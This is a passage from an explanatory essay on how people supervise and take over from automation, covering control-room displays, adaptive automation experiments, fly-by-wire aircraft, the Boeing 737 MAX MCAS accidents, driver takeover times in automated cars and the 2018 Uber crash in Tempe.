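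Each of these operators used three kinds of display. One was a computer version of the plant's original wall panels, another added some graphics and small trend charts, and the third, an ecological display, showed relationships such as the balance of mass and energy. All three had the same alarms and much the same style of interaction, so the experiment compared what operators could see more than how they could act. It had six scenarios, only three of which operators could resolve by following plant procedures. As the operators worked, an expert scored them against a list of desirable actions drawn up beforehand.

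Lau and colleagues expected the ecological displays to help most with the unfamiliar problems. The displays helped with these only while operators were monitoring the plant before the first alarm. They made no clear difference on the other tasks, including handling unfamiliar problems after the alarm, but six operators are too few to rule out a small benefit on those tasks. The original panels may also have had an advantage, since the operators came from a plant that used them.

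A display that helps only before the alarm sounds is still valuable, because noticing a fault earlier gives operators more time to respond. Suppose a fault becomes irreversible after 12 minutes and the first alarm sounds after 7. An operator who relies on the alarm has 5 minutes to act, while one watching a display that shows the fault after 2 minutes has 10. This gain depends on the operator watching, and few people can watch a display attentively for long when little on it is changing.

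Seeing more can also make people more likely to take over from the automation. Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues (2017), in *Ecological Interface Design for Fault Diagnosis of Automated Advice in ATC*, tested an ecological display in simulated air traffic control. Controllers monitored a system that detected conflicts between aircraft and recommended how to resolve them, and they could intervene when its advice looked wrong. Links in the display also led them to take control when there was no fault. This may be acceptable if the controller's own solution is just as safe. It is a more serious problem if the automation usually does better, or if the extra work leaves the controller too busy to notice a real fault.

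### From a factory to a cockpit

Ecological displays mainly help people see what a system is doing, but a 1989 study by Benson, Govindaraj, Mitchell and Krosner changed the controls as well as the display. Participants supervised the movement of parts in a simulated automated factory. The conventional interface had menus, function keys, typed commands and pages of text. The direct manipulation interface always showed the important information and took input only from a mouse. According to Ballas and colleagues, direct manipulation did better on three of five measures of things such as cost, inventory and late deliveries.

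These measures are useful because a factory manager cares more about late deliveries than about how quickly someone clicks. But the two interfaces differed in several ways, so the benefit might have come from the continuous display, the mouse or the combination. A manufacturer would want to know which before deciding what to install.

Ballas, Heitmeyer and Pérez designed their 1992 experiment at the US Naval Research Laboratory to separate these influences. They also asked whether direct manipulation helps a person resume a task that a computer has been doing, which matters more for automation. They studied adaptive automation, in which a computer takes over a task while the person is busy and hands it back when the workload drops.

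Twenty members of the laboratory's staff took part, two of them licensed pilots. Each person had two tasks on one screen. In the tracking task, they used a joystick to keep a gunsight on an enemy aircraft. In the tactical task, they judged whether approaching fighters, other aircraft and missile sites were hostile or neutral. The tracking task alternated between moderate and high difficulty. The computer took over the tactical task when tracking became hard, and the person had to resume it when tracking became easier.

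In the simple tactical decisions, a red target was hostile and a blue one was neutral, so the person only had to confirm the computer's judgment. Amber targets required more thought. An aircraft was hostile if its speed was 800 and neutral if its speed was 300. A fighter was hostile if it kept a constant bearing and neutral if it was bearing away. For a missile site, the person had to judge whether their own aircraft would come within its range.

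The researchers combined two displays with two methods of input. A radar-like picture with moving symbols had low semantic distance because it resembled the way a pilot thinks about the situation, while a table of target data had high semantic distance. A touchscreen gave direct engagement, since people touched the target itself and then a strip marked HOSTILE or NEUTRAL. A keypad gave indirect engagement, since people pressed one key for the judgment and another for the target's number. The table was a strong alternative to the picture because it updated continuously and showed only the attribute needed for each decision.

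Five people used each combination. To measure the automation deficit, the researchers compared response times on the first decision after takeover with those on the seventh, about a minute later.

| Display | Input | First decision after takeover | Seventh decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving picture | Touchscreen (direct manipulation) | Fast | About as fast as the first |
| Moving picture | Keypad | Slower | Faster than the first |
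| Table | Touchscreen | Slower | Faster than the first |
| Table | Keypad (command language) | Slow | Still slow |

People using direct manipulation had virtually no automation deficit. Those with only the picture or only the touchscreen started slowly and then improved. A small deficit can be misleading, as the last row shows. Someone who takes 4 seconds on both decisions has no deficit, but is slower than someone who takes 2 seconds on both. People using the command language showed little deficit because they had not recovered by the seventh decision. Further analysis suggested that they might still struggle a minute or so after takeover when events came quickly.

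Twelve of the participants repeated the experiment four months later, after three minutes of retraining. For these twelve, the deficit differed clearly between the four interfaces, F(3,8) = 11.9, p < .002. The F statistic compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, and chance alone would usually produce a value near 1. The result is statistically strong, but it rests on an average of three people per interface. The full group of 20 showed a similar pattern in the first round.

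The advantage was also brief. Over all the decisions, speed and accuracy did not differ significantly among the four interfaces, because people using the other three caught up when targets arrived more slowly. An organisation that measured average performance might see no reason to prefer direct manipulation. The case for it depends on whether the first few seconds matter, as they would for a pilot who takes over just as a missile site comes into range.

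The best display also depended on the decision. The deficit was larger with the table for amber targets and larger with the picture for simple confirmations (F(1,16) = 7.89, p < .02), although this pattern was weaker four months later. Ballas and colleagues mention a proposal that direct manipulation works by replacing difficult thinking with looking and moving. Someone who only has to check whether a word is red has little thinking to replace, and the rest of the picture is a distraction. The experiment fits other cockpit research they cite, in which maps that moved with the pilot's view improved performance, but in emergencies a checklist helped and a diagram of the controls did not.

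Accuracy was 95% for confirmations and 78% for the harder classifications. People did worst when they had to tell whether a fighter's bearing was changing, which is much like judging how fast a tank is filling from a meter that shows only the level.

The touchscreen made the tactical task easier to resume, but in the first moments after takeover, people who used it tracked the enemy aircraft less well than people who used the keypad. This happened even though people had been tracking without a break. Reaching for a moving target with one hand seems to have interfered with following another by joystick. A designer would have to know which task was more urgent before choosing the touchscreen.

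The experiment may have favoured the picture because activity picked up just before the computer handed the task back. Both displays showed the same events, but only people using the picture noticed this increase. They felt more aware of the situation and better able to anticipate the takeover, which Ballas and colleagues suggest could have improved their performance. In real use, a display that helps people sense a coming takeover would be an advantage, but a sudden equipment failure might give no such warning.

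The questionnaires are weaker evidence than the response times. The interfaces differed significantly on five of the 24 rating scales, and chance alone would produce about one such difference at the usual 5% threshold. Participants could recall general facts about the automated period, such as the number of targets, but not the details. The picture seems to have kept them ready to resume the task without giving them a full record of what the computer had done.

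### Modelling the operator

Distance and engagement were hard to separate. If each contributed independently, people with neither the picture nor the touchscreen should have had the combined deficits of the two hybrid interfaces, but they did not. Ballas and colleagues also noted that the theory gave no guidance on practical matters, such as where to place the two windows so that people could use one hand for each task, and that it lacked the quantitative detail of formal models that predict performance.

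*Towards demystification of direct manipulation* (Kieras, Meyer and Ballas, 2001) applied cognitive modelling to this problem. A cognitive model is a computer simulation of how a person sees, thinks and moves. It breaks a task into small steps and determines which can overlap and which have to wait. For example, a person might find a target in 0.4 seconds, decide in 0.6 and respond in 0.5. These steps take 1.5 seconds one after another, but 1.25 if half of the response overlaps with the decision. A touchscreen and a keypad can allow different amounts of overlap, because a touchscreen requires the person to look where they are pointing and a keypad may not.

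Kieras and colleagues used this approach to examine the gulf of execution and compare the touchscreen with the keypad in detail. They treated the directness of an interface as the result of several interacting processes, which makes its effect on performance hard to predict by intuition. This helps explain why the touchscreen could help with one task and interfere with another. A designer can also use a model to test a change before building it, although the predictions are only as good as the model's assumptions about what the person is trying to do.

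*ATIM* (2026) applies similar methods to digital control rooms. It uses ACT-R, a general simulation of human thinking, to model how long operators take to act. Participants read a written procedure, found the corresponding values on a simulated control panel and checked them with a mouse, while the researchers recorded their movements and response times. These are realistic routine tasks, but the procedure specified what to look for. In an unfamiliar fault, working that out may take most of the time.

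Replacing old panels with screens has not removed semantic distance. *Quantifying Interface Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms* (2026) reports an error rate of 4.25% in controlled tasks. Confusion errors were the largest category, at 27.3%, and operators made mistakes even when they followed the procedure correctly. The paper attributes some of these mistakes to the procedure and the screen using different terms, which operators had to translate between as they worked. An error rate alone cannot establish that cause. A direct test would compare the same tasks with matching and mismatched terms.

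If an error rate of about 4% applied independently to each of 20 steps in a procedure, the chance of at least one error would be 58%. Many slips would be harmless or easy to correct if the operator could see them. But according to the 2026 paper, when feedback after an action is late or unclear, operators wrongly infer that the system has changed state and continue on that assumption. The crew at Three Mile Island did this when the valve light went out.

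Digital displays also depend on more equipment. In a 2025 report for the NRC, O'Hara, Gunther and colleagues warn that degraded digital instruments could affect operators' performance and therefore the safety of the plant. The risk applies particularly to integrated displays, because one faulty sensor can distort a whole figure. Operators therefore still need access to the individual readings and a warning when these conflict.

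### How much time a better display can save

In the cockpit experiment, direct manipulation removed a delay at the start of a task in which each response took a few seconds. A display of a plant's condition can save much more time, because it speeds up diagnosis.

The Beznau crew reportedly found their stuck valve in three minutes. Operators at Three Mile Island had about 100 minutes, so if they had found theirs as quickly, they would have had ample time to close the second valve. Faster recognition can help only if operators can still take an effective action, as they could at Three Mile Island.

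The evidence therefore supports investing in better displays for processes that leave people minutes to act, especially for faults that no procedure covers. The evidence is weaker on how best to combine people with automation that switches on and off. An NRC review found that such adaptive automation helped operators recognise and recover from automation failures, but that research on this was limited and designers had little guidance on how the automation should interact with operators. Moreover, people in the Naval Research Laboratory experiment took over when the other task became easier, whereas the plant operators Bainbridge described usually had to take over because something had gone wrong.

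## Aircraft flight controls and the Boeing 737 MAX

In an aircraft with mechanical controls, cables and rods run from the pilot's stick or column to the movable surfaces on the wings and tail. In a small aircraft, the pilot moves the surfaces by hand and feels the air pushing back. Moving the surfaces on a larger aircraft takes more strength than a pilot has, so hydraulic cylinders move them and a separate mechanism imitates the air's resistance.

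Fly-by-wire replaces the cables with electrical signals and puts a computer between the pilot and the surfaces. The pilot pulls the stick back to request a result, such as a certain rate of pitching up, and the computer works out how far to move each surface. This is still direct manipulation in most respects, because the pilot makes a physical movement and sees the horizon shift at once. But the pilot now specifies the aircraft's motion rather than the positions of the surfaces that produce it.

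### An aircraft no pilot could balance

The X-29, an American research aircraft with forward-swept wings, could not have flown without this arrangement. According to DARPA's *X-29*, it was the most aerodynamically unstable aircraft ever built. Designers usually make an aircraft stable by having the tail push down to balance the lift of the wings, which adds drag. The X-29's designers accepted instability to avoid that drag, and used three redundant computers to keep the nose from swinging away.

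Before the X-29's first flight in 1984, engineers expected a disturbance to double in as little as 0.14 seconds at the highest air loads. *Dynamics and Controls Flight Testing of the X-29A Airplane* (Gera, 1986) compares the aircraft to a weather vane pointing backwards. By the delay condition derived earlier, a person could control such a disturbance only if the total delay was below about 0.2 seconds. With a more typical delay of 0.3 seconds, a nose that was one degree off would be more than four degrees off before the first correction began. The aircraft's computers issued up to 40 commands a second, according to NASA (2021), and at that rate the error could grow by only about 13% between commands.

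Some estimates of human delay in balancing tasks are well under 0.2 seconds, so an exceptional pilot might in theory have held the nose steady for a moment. But the machinery that moves the control surfaces adds more delay, and the pilot could have done nothing else at the same time.

Because the computers kept the aircraft stable, the pilot did not have to react quickly. Gera's team fitted a simplified model to the aircraft's response to the stick and found an equivalent delay of more than 0.2 seconds, longer than the doubling time. None of the pilots remarked on a delay, even when flying in close formation. Gera notes that the aircraft's response depended more on the control system than on the airframe.

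The pilots liked the result, except that the aircraft tended to float above the runway if they began to level off for landing slightly too early. They then had to push the stick forward repeatedly to get it down. Gera describes this as common in systems where the stick commands a rate of pitch and the computer then holds the attitude. The computer was following the pilots' commands correctly, but controlling pitch this way was awkward when landing.

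A pilot cannot take over the balancing if all the computers fail, so the safety of such an aircraft depends on redundancy. Pilots of a conventional airliner have much more time to react, but the designers of its controls must decide how two pilots will share them.

### Sidesticks and Air France 447

The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, has fly-by-wire controls and sidesticks. Each pilot has a small spring-loaded stick on the outer side of the cockpit, and the two sticks are not connected, so moving one does not move the other. If both pilots move their sticks, the computer adds the two inputs together, up to the maximum that one stick could command, and a recorded voice warns of a dual input. Either pilot can press a button to take priority. When Boeing adopted fly-by-wire in the 777, it kept large linked columns, which move together. Some newer Gulfstream business jets use electric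 motors to make their two sidesticks move together.

The uncoupled design is lighter and simpler, and it has no linkage that could jam. Its defenders can also argue that the monitoring pilot should watch the flight instruments, because a stick shows only what a pilot has commanded and not what the aircraft is doing. With linked controls, the second pilot can feel a mistaken input before the aircraft has fully responded, and it is obvious when the two pilots are trying to do opposite things.

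The loss of Air France 447 is the best-known case for this argument. The aircraft, an Airbus A330, was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on the night of 1 June 2009 when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers switched to a reduced mode that no longer prevented a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. The pilot in the right-hand seat pulled back on the stick and kept pulling for much of the descent. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

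The left-hand pilot saw on the instruments that the aircraft was climbing, and said so. But the right-hand stick was on the far side of a dark cockpit, and the left stick did not move with it. About a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, the left-hand pilot took priority, and the right-hand pilot took it back almost at once without announcing it. The captain, who had been resting, returned to the cockpit soon afterwards. In the last minute, the right-hand pilot first mentioned having held the stick fully back for some time. The captain objected immediately, but by then the aircraft was below 10,000 feet and falling at more than 10,000 feet a minute.

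The crew could not see the state of the aircraft clearly either. The cockpit did not display the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air, although this angle determines whether an aircraft is stalling. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped because the measured airspeed had fallen so low that the computers rejected the angle readings as invalid. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. Immediate feedback, one of the main benefits of direct manipulation, therefore made the correct action look like a mistake.

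French investigators found that the failure messages did not let the crew diagnose the blocked probes quickly or connect them with the right procedure, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

Linked sticks would probably have revealed the sustained pull sooner. It is harder to judge whether they would have saved the aircraft, because the crew also had to recognise the stall, and they missed other signs, such as the rapid loss of height. The Boeing 737 MAX had linked columns and a trim control that both pilots could see and touch, yet two crews lost control of their aircraft.

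### The trim wheel and MCAS

The 737's tail has a large surface, the stabilizer, and a smaller one hinged to it, the elevator, which the pilots move with their control columns. Moving the stabilizer is called trimming. Satcom Guru's *Stabilizer Trim* (2018) explains that the purpose of trimming is to reduce the force on the column to zero, so that the pilot does not have to keep pushing or pulling.

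Pilots normally trim the stabilizer with switches on the control column, which run an electric motor. Cables also connect the stabilizer mechanism to a wheel beside each pilot's knee. The wheels turn whenever the stabilizer moves, and a pilot can grab one to stop it or turn it by hand. The wheel suits direct manipulation well because it is always in view, moves with the stabilizer, and works without electricity.

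The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which trimmed the nose down when this happened. It worked only when the autopilot was off and the flaps were up. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, so a single faulty sensor could activate it.

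A pilot could interrupt MCAS with the trim switches, but five seconds after the pilot released them, MCAS would trim the nose down again if the sensor still showed a high angle of attack. The designers assumed that pilots would use the switches to return the aircraft to neutral trim each time. If a pilot stopped short of neutral, the next activation started with the aircraft already trimmed nose-down.

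MCAS also changed what happened when a pilot pulled back on the column. On other 737s, pulling back cuts off any nose-down trim, so a pilot's instinctive reaction stops the problem. MCAS was supposed to work while the pilot was pulling back, so Boeing disabled this cutoff while MCAS was active, as the *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) by Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau (EAIB) describes. Pilots had no way to know this, because the column looked and felt the same as before and their manuals and training did not mention MCAS.

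### Lion Air 610

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a left angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The left control column began shaking to warn of a stall, and the two pilots' airspeed and altitude displays disagreed. When the crew raised the flaps, MCAS activated.

Boeing had designed the MAX to display a message when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but the software showed the message only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack indicator, which Lion Air had not chosen. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, the crew therefore had no indication of which sensor was causing the warnings.

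MCAS trimmed the nose down more than 20 times in the last six minutes. The captain kept the aircraft under control for several minutes by trimming the nose up after each activation. Meanwhile, the first officer took about four minutes to find the checklist for unreliable airspeed, and air traffic control gave the crew eight heading changes. Neither pilot identified the trim as the main problem.

The captain then handed control to the first officer without explaining the need to keep trimming. The stabilizer stood at 5.4 units, where a lower number means more nose-down trim and one unit is about one degree. MCAS moved it to 3.4, and the first officer brought it back only to 3.6. Each repeat of this exchange would move the stabilizer another 1.8 units nose-down, and two more would bring it to the end of its scale. The pull on the column reached 103 pounds, but the aircraft still descended.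 All 189 people on board died.

The linked columns and trim wheel gave the first officer the same physical information as the captain, but they could not show what the captain had been doing for the past few minutes. KNKT could not establish why the captain did not mention it. The captain may have been too busy, expected the first officer to notice, or been trimming without fully realising it.

Another crew had flown the same aircraft the day before with the same fault and landed safely. They noticed the automatic trimming and used two cutout switches to disconnect the electric motor. When the captain switched the motor back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he turned it off again and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight, using the wheel as its designers intended. The crew had discussed the aircraft's recent faults with an engineer before departure, which KNKT thinks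 may have helped them.

### Ethiopian Airlines 302

After the Lion Air accident, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered a flight manual change that told pilots to respond to this failure by using the cutout switches and leaving the motor off for the rest of the flight. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 used the switches within about 38 seconds. This time and those below are measured from the first activation of MCAS and come from the EAIB's reconstruction.

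| Time (min:s) | Event | Stabilizer (units) |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | MCAS trims nose down for 9 seconds | 4.6 to 2.1 |
| 0:14 | Captain trims up for about 2 seconds | 2.3 |
| 0:22 | MCAS activates again, and the captain overrides it | 2.3 afterwards |
| 0:38 | Crew disconnects the trim motor | 2.3 |
| 1:21 | Overspeed warning starts | 2.3 |
| 1:56 | First officer reports that manual trim is not working | 2.3 |
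| 3:11 | Motor is on again, and the captain makes two brief inputs | 2.3 |
| 3:21 | MCAS activates for about 5 seconds | 2.3 to 1.0 |
| 3:44 | Recordings end | |

The captain had undone the second activation but very little of the first. At the rate the switches had been moving the stabilizer, about 12 more seconds of trimming would have returned it to 4.6 units. After the crew disconnected the motor, they could move the stabilizer only by turning the trim wheel by hand. *Ethiopian interim report on Max 737*, a forum copy of the investigators' earlier findings, gives 15 turns for each unit of trim, so the same correction would have taken about 35 turns.

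The wheel was also very hard to turn. At high speed the air presses heavily on the stabilizer, and pulling back on the column adds to the load on its mechanism. The pilots had to keep pulling to hold the nose up and stay in the air, which made the wheel stiffer. The first officer gave up trying to turn it after about nine seconds.

Later simulator sessions support the first officer's account. FlightGlobal's *Simulator tests demonstrate 737 Max manual trim difficulties* describes conditions in which pilots struggled to trim by hand or could not. An American crew that flew a similar scenario during routine training found recovery close to impossible, according to ATW's *US pilots stunned by Ethiopian MAX crash simulator scenario*. AVweb's *Rollercoaster Technique Could Have Helped 737 MAX Crews* discusses an old remedy in which the pilots relax their pull, let the nose drop, trim quickly while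 the load is lighter, and pull up again. This technique loses height, and the Ethiopian crew had only about 1,500 feet when they disconnected the motor, although they later climbed.

While the motor was off, the crew pulled with an average force of 94 pounds for two and a half minutes. US certification rules allow up to 75 pounds for a short time with both hands, and 10 pounds for a long time. The nose rose when both pilots pulled and fell when only one did. The captain repeatedly asked for help pulling, which left the first officer less time for anything else. The crew probably reconnected the motor because they could not hold the aircraft much longer. This restored the trim switches but also let MCAS act again. They made two brief trim inputs instead of one long one, and the fourth MCAS activation pushed the nose down too far for them to recover, killing all 157 people on board.

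The warnings contradicted one another throughout. The left column was shaking as if the aircraft were too slow, while for more than two minutes a clacking alarm correctly warned that it was too fast. The engines stayed near take-off power, and the airspeed passed the 340-knot limit, which kept the wheel hard to turn. Slowing down would have made it easier to turn, but a stall warning gives a pilot an understandable reason to keep the power on.

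Investigators disagreed about how much weight to give the crew's actions. According to Flightradar24, the Ethiopian report names only MCAS activation as the probable cause. France's investigation bureau, the BEA, objected that the report did not adequately address the crew's performance. AINonline's *French BEA Concurs with NTSB on Gaps in ET Max Crash Report* (2023) summarises the French view that the crew used too little electric trim and did not reduce thrust, which made the forces unmanageable. The airline had also relied entirely on an electronic document system to tell pilots about MCAS.

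The French criticism is consistent with the flight data, but it does not excuse the design. The crew identified the fault far sooner than the Lion Air crew that survived, but a safe outcome still depended on their reducing speed and finishing the trim correction in the right order while conflicting alarms sounded. The trim wheel was visible and within reach the whole time, but they could not use it because they had neither the strength to turn it nor a free pair of hands.

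### The three-second assumption

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake. It classified this hazard as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", because it expected pilots to deal with it. Following FAA guidance, it assumed that pilots would respond to a change in flight within three seconds. It expected them to notice the trim wheel turning, the nose dropping or the column getting heavier, and then trim the aircraft to relieve the force on the column. If the unwanted trimming continued, it expected them to recognise a runaway stabilizer and follow a memorised procedure.

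The crews reacted about as fast as Boeing had assumed. The captain of the Lion Air accident flight pulled back within two seconds of the first MCAS activation, and the captain of the previous day's flight responded in two to three. But both were reacting to the force on the column, and pulling did not stop MCAS. The accident captain started to use the trim switches only after MCAS had been trimming for 10 seconds the first time and 8 seconds the second. At its normal rate of 0.27 degrees a second, MCAS could complete its full 2.5-degree movement in just over nine seconds.

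The crew that landed safely needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem, more than 70 times the assumed response time of three seconds, and the crew of flight 610 never understood it. Three seconds was a reasonable estimate of how soon a pilot would start to react, but Boeing's safety case depended on how soon the pilot would respond correctly.

Boeing's simulator tests could not have revealed this difference. Engineers moved the stabilizer as MCAS would have but did not simulate the faulty sensor, so the test pilots experienced none of the other warnings. A heavy column and a turning trim wheel are easy to interpret when nothing else is wrong. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect pilots' responses.

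Boeing considered repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single one, since it expected pilots to trim fully each time. During development, it also increased the maximum movement from 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees at low speeds. KNKT found that Boeing had tested only the smaller movement in the simulator. But the NTSB reports that pilots reassessed the hazard in a simulator after the increase and did not change its classification, which is hard to reconcile with KNKT's account.

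The "major" hazard classification meant that Boeing did not have to carry out a fault tree analysis, which traces the combinations of failures that could lead to an accident. KNKT argues that more rigorous analyses could have exposed the dependence on one sensor. Stall warnings had gone off during or shortly after take-off 25 times on 737s in the preceding 17 years, so Boeing had reason to expect false readings.

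### The redesign

Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide for 20 months. Boeing changed MCAS so that it activates only if both sensors agree, and only once in response to a false reading. Boeing also limited how far MCAS can move the stabilizer, so that pilots can always override it with the column. This preset limit is the change that addresses the problem of force. According to FlightGlobal, the FAA says that after any foreseeable failure of the trim system, a pilot can now control pitch with the column alone, without exceptional "skill, strength or alertness". Simulators had to reproduce the real forces on the trim wheel, so that pilots would learn in training how heavy it can get.

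In its review of the aircraft, the FAA (2022) lists seven safety issues, including MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands, its power over the trim, and the crews' recognition and response. Boeing also had to submit fault trees for the new design, which it had not needed for the old one. An independent panel accepted them (FAA, *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report*, 2022).

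The new design requires much less of pilots, but the assumption about their response times applied to other aircraft too. In 2019 the NTSB asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure, and to develop tested methods for checking how pilots respond. It also recommended systems that would help a crew identify the most urgent action when several alerts occur at once. In December 2020 the US Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which directed the FAA to require safety assessments based on realistic pilot response times.

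Choosing a realistic figure will be difficult. Three crews faced essentially the same fault in the same type of aircraft. The fastest, which had the advantage of a published warning about MCAS, disconnected the trim motor after 38 seconds but still ran out of time. Another took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem, and the third never understood it.

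## Automated cars and the driver who must take over

Driving was Shneiderman's favourite example of direct manipulation, because the driver turns the wheel and immediately sees the car respond. In an automated car, the driver can still see the road but no longer steers. Their job becomes supervisory control, and they may have to start driving again within a few seconds.

The engineering body SAE International ranks driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. The takeover problem arises mainly at Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must constantly watch the road and step in whenever necessary. The UN rules for driver control assistance systems, published on EUR-Lex, treat these systems as Level 2. At Level 3, the driver may do something else, such as watch a film, until the car issues a takeover request, an alert telling them to resume driving.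 A Level 4 car can bring itself to a safe stop without help, so it may not need a driver on board.

Level 2 therefore depends on people paying attention while very little happens, which Bainbridge argued they do badly. Level 3 doesn't require constant attention, but it works only if the car alerts the driver early enough for them to take over.

### How quickly drivers take over

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Takeover time ran from the alert, or from the critical event if there was no alert, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The studies gave 520 average times for different groups and conditions. These averages had a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds, and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Individual drivers' times varied more, because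 each figure is already an average. At 130 km/h, a car travels 98 metres in 2.72 seconds.

The longest average takeover time came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, which let people take their time. Zhang and colleagues distinguish between how fast drivers can take over and how fast they want to. Drivers with time to spare may check the mirrors or adjust their seat first. Differences in takeover time can therefore reflect whether the car gave plenty of warning or the driver faced an emergency.

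Some studies compared two conditions directly, which gives better evidence of cause and effect:

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | 1.35 seconds longer |
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 seconds longer |
| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | 0.29 seconds longer |
| Takeover request instead of none | 0.58 seconds shorter |
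| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 second shorter |

Drivers are much slower to take over when holding a phone than when watching a film on a fixed screen, partly because they have to move their arms back to the driving position. In one experiment cited by Zhang and colleagues, that movement took longer than perceiving and processing the alert. Practice makes drivers faster, so laboratory averages may be too optimistic. Most of the studies tested the same people repeatedly, while a driver on the road may not have had to take over for months.

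These delays can combine. In a statistical model that Zhang and colleagues fitted to all the data, the average takeover time is 2.15 seconds when the situation is urgent, the alert is audible, and the driver is doing a visual task with empty hands and no other traffic to consider. Holding a device multiplies this time by about 1.26 and having to consider other traffic by about 1.20, so a driver facing both would take about 3.3 seconds.

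The average takeover times probably understate the danger because they leave out people who never responded. Crashes depend on the slowest drivers rather than the average one, and conditions that raised the average also tended to widen the spread (r = 0.82). Nearly all the studies used simulators, where drivers may feel less urgency than on a road.

### Touching the wheel and understanding the road

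Many experiments count a takeover as complete when the driver has turned the wheel by 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal by 10%. A driver can do either before working out what is ahead. Zhang and colleagues cite studies in which drivers with a heavy workload or little time reacted quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. The 737 MAX crews likewise reacted within seconds without understanding the fault.

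Of two earlier reviews of how much time drivers need to take over well, one judged less than 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and the other considered 10 seconds adequate. Zhang and colleagues did not propose a safe figure, because they analysed average times and a crash may result from one extreme delay, for example when a driver has fallen asleep. They also measured how quickly people took over, not how well. To give drivers more time, they recommended longer-range sensors or communication between vehicles. They expected less from new kinds of alert. For example, alerts that indicated the direction of a hazard did not make people respond sooner, although they might help people choose the right response.

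### The ten-second rule

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, which steers and controls speed on roads that have a physical barrier between opposing traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists. The original version allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, and the current one allows up to 130 km/h.

When the car needs the driver to take over, it issues a "transition demand" and keeps driving. It must make the warning more insistent within 4 seconds. If the driver has not responded, the car may begin stopping by itself, but no sooner than 10 seconds after the demand began. If there is a severe failure, it may begin stopping immediately. The driver can still take over while the car is slowing down.

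Ten seconds is nearly four times the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the demand to take over must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it. At 130 km/h, the car travels 361 metres in 10 seconds. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, normally the regulation's target maximum for this kind of stop, takes another 9 seconds and 163 metres. The demand must therefore come at least 524 metres before the exit.

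If avoiding a sudden collision would take braking of 5 metres per second squared or more, the regulation requires the car to perform an emergency manoeuvre, with full braking if necessary, without relying on the driver. The ten seconds are for an orderly takeover, and the car stops automatically if the driver is asleep or too slow.

The car must also check that the driver is available, by detecting at least two signs in the previous 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls. When the driver switches the system off, the car must ensure that they have control of the steering. These checks can show that someone is awake and holding the wheel, but not that they have noticed a lorry in the next lane. When the car issues a transition demand, it must turn off films and other entertainment on its own screens. It cannot turn off a phone in the driver's hand, although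 a handheld device causes one of the longest delays in taking over.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The following times come from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

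| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | | Looks down towards a phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the system classifies them as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Changes the classification to an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "unknown" | Looking down |
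| 2.6 | Changes the classification to a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Finds an unknown object partly in the lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Finds a bicycle directly ahead, recognises an emergency and holds back braking | Looking down |
| About 1.0 | Still holding back braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Switches off when the operator takes the wheel | Starts to steer |

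The car was travelling at 44 mph when the radar first detected the pedestrian and at 39 mph when it hit them. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The system detected the pedestrian early but failed to predict where they were going. Whenever it changed its classification of an object, it discarded its record of the object's earlier movement. It then assumed that an object newly classified as "unknown" was stationary, even though the sensors had been tracking someone across the road for several seconds. The system was also not designed to predict that a person would cross outside a crosswalk.

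When the system finally detected the emergency, it delayed braking for one second without alerting the operator. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay was meant to give the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over. After that second, the system would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision within its braking limits, not just to make an impact less severe.

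The operator could see the route and the car's movement on a tablet and use it to log unusual events, but it gave no warning while the system kept changing its classification. The first alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, less than the average simple reaction time.

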